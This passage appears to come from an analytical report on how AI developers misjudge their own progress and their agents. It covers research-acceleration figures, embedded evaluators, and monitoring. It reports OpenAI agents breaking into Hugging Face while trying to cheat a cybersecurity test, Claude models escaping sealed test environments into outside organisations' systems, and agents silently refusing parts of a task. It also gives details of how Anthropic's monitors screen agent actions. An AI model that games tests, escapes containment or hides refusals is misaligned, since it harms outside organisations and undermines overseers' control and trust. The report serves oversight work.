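Anthropic's system card that month found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would work only about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup might be even smaller. If researchers did everything they used to do, and agents led 35 extra tasks for every 100 of theirs, Claude's share would also be 26%, but nobody would have saved any time.

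OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

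OpenAI is fairly open about what its figures leave out. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If difficult tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, excluding them could make the agents look more reliable than they are.

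The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the evidence points to rapid progress but no sudden explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simple illustration, a loop might sustain itself when each gain leads to another of the same size. If each gain leads to one only a tenth to a fifth as large, the total from an initial gain of 1 will level off between 1.11 and 1.25.

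*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up the rest of Naam's case. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He expects each further improvement to require more money and computing power than the last, and he saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. He also said he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

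### Is progress accelerating?

METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before challenged the last of Naam's points. METR had extensive access to the company and compared its rate of progress on well-specified tasks as of October 2026 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

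*Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics complained about a lack of rigour, partly because Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version. Others said that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That could be true without contradicting METR, because computing power may drive much of the progress, whatever its speed, without explaining why the speed changed.

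The choice of index also affects how large a capability gain appears. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch's public index, while on Anthropic's version it looked like six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's. A company could therefore be right that the skills it cares about most have jumped, while outsiders using a public index are also right to report nothing unusual.

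Anthropic may have misjudged its own pace in September, but a doubled rate also has to last for a while before anyone can call it sustained. After two months at double speed, a company is only two months ahead of where it would otherwise be, which is easy to miss if each measurement can be wrong by a month or two in either direction. Anthropic was more cautious in its next statement, a few days before METR's study came out, when it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

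Nobody outside the companies has a regular series of measurements that could settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, each from its own records, and METR's study depended on data that others cannot see.

### How late companies learned what their agents had done

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

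According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was therefore already measuring their hacking skills, and it probably thought they had some. It seems to have misjudged whether they would use those skills outside the test and whether the test environment would contain them. The week's delay after the attack ended was a different failure, one of monitoring. Consistent with this, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with more restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

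On 7 August OpenAI also placed extra restrictions on its Astra model, after preliminary evidence that the model's cyber capabilities might be critical, the highest level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI would have needed to make this new judgement about capability even if it had noticed the July attack within minutes.

Anthropic's case points more clearly to poor monitoring. At the end of July it disclosed that, as early as April, Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations. A company can make this mistake without underestimating a model, because even a modest model can reach the internet if somebody has left the connection open. At least three months passed between the first event and the disclosure, but Anthropic may have noticed earlier and investigated before telling the public.

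In another case of slow reporting, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal intrusion 83 days late. All three incidents were more serious than the companies first knew, but people can also overestimate what agents have done. According to the investor news feed Webull, Anthropic reported that Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Until then, the staff presumably thought the agents had done more work than they had.

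Anthropic's monitoring figures show how a developer can miss things its own systems do. In August about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Those 50 will include the worst if the software ranks the transcripts well, but a person may never see behaviour that the software was not built to recognise.

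### Google before and after ChatGPT

Developers can also misjudge each other. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, caught Google entirely by surprise. Yet Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company had presented its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Google announced a rival chatbot three months after ChatGPT's release and has since put enormous effort into its Gemini models.

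Google had built something similar to ChatGPT, so it probably did not underestimate what the technology could do. It more likely underestimated how many people would want a chatbot that still made frequent mistakes. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, which suggests that it did not expect such demand either and that Google's error was understandable.

Google may also have had good reasons to wait. False answers could harm a search company's reputation more than a young research company's, and good answers might reduce clicks on search advertisements. Like the manufacturers that Henderson and Clark studied, Google had the parts of the new product but was organised around an old one. To tell a mistaken forecast from a deliberate delay, we would need to know what Google's managers expected of chatbots before November 2022.

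Google is just as easy to misjudge now. The same post says that Google cannot keep up with the leaders, and cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. The survey is some evidence of which coding tools customers choose, but much weaker evidence of how capable Google's models are.

### Divided teams, fast growth and money

Divided teams could explain some of the late detection. The people who run a hacking test may not see the network records, and the security staff who do see them may not know about the test. This is an inference from how large companies divide their work, and the dates alone cannot confirm it. Divided teams do not explain the METR trial well, because each programmer had all of their own times and still misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower.

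Cases where growth exceeded a developer's plans are easier to document. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth in a year. Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. Demand growing tenfold a year rises by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, while demand growing 80-fold triples, so by the end of March Anthropic would have had nearly 70% more demand than it had planned for. Meanwhile, xAI had more computing power than it could use and was handing a data centre to Anthropic, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

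Anthropic had the best view of its own products but still badly underestimated demand for them. It is harder to show that this growth made the company worse at monitoring its models. The first of its agents' intrusions came in April, just after the surge, but a single coincidence is weak evidence. Comparing how quickly Anthropic detected incidents in busy and quiet months would be a better test.

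Commercial interests can lead a company to overstate or understate what its models can do. A company about to sell shares wants to look as if it is moving fast, and OpenAI had publicly promised its research intern by September. But a company may also prefer a low estimate, because a high one can trigger its own safety rules or invite regulation. Anthropic had both kinds of reason in the autumn of 2026, so we cannot infer from its incentives which way its figures are likely to be wrong.

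Some of what the companies published went against their interests. OpenAI, for example, reported how often its agents needed help. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers the same weekend and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He evidently believed the acceleration was real. As with governments, OpenAI's decision to keep developing its models does not show that it misjudged them.

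### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders see what employees see. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on independent outside evaluation.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo would benefit if companies agreed, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound.

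Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. This made the choice awkward, because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information,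 such as customer data and details of model design. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing inspectors inside large banks. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His warning that they will miss things is fair, but even a small team can be useful if it checks the arguments behind a company's most important decisions. METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's risk report without being based at the company.

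OpenAI has moved more slowly. A few weeks after Altman's pledge, it fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. According to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff are afraid, an evaluator will learn less from them, even with full access to documents.

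On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He also welcomes OpenAI's later decision to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Publishing these scores regularly lets outsiders look for an acceleration themselves, although they still have to trust the company to report every model.
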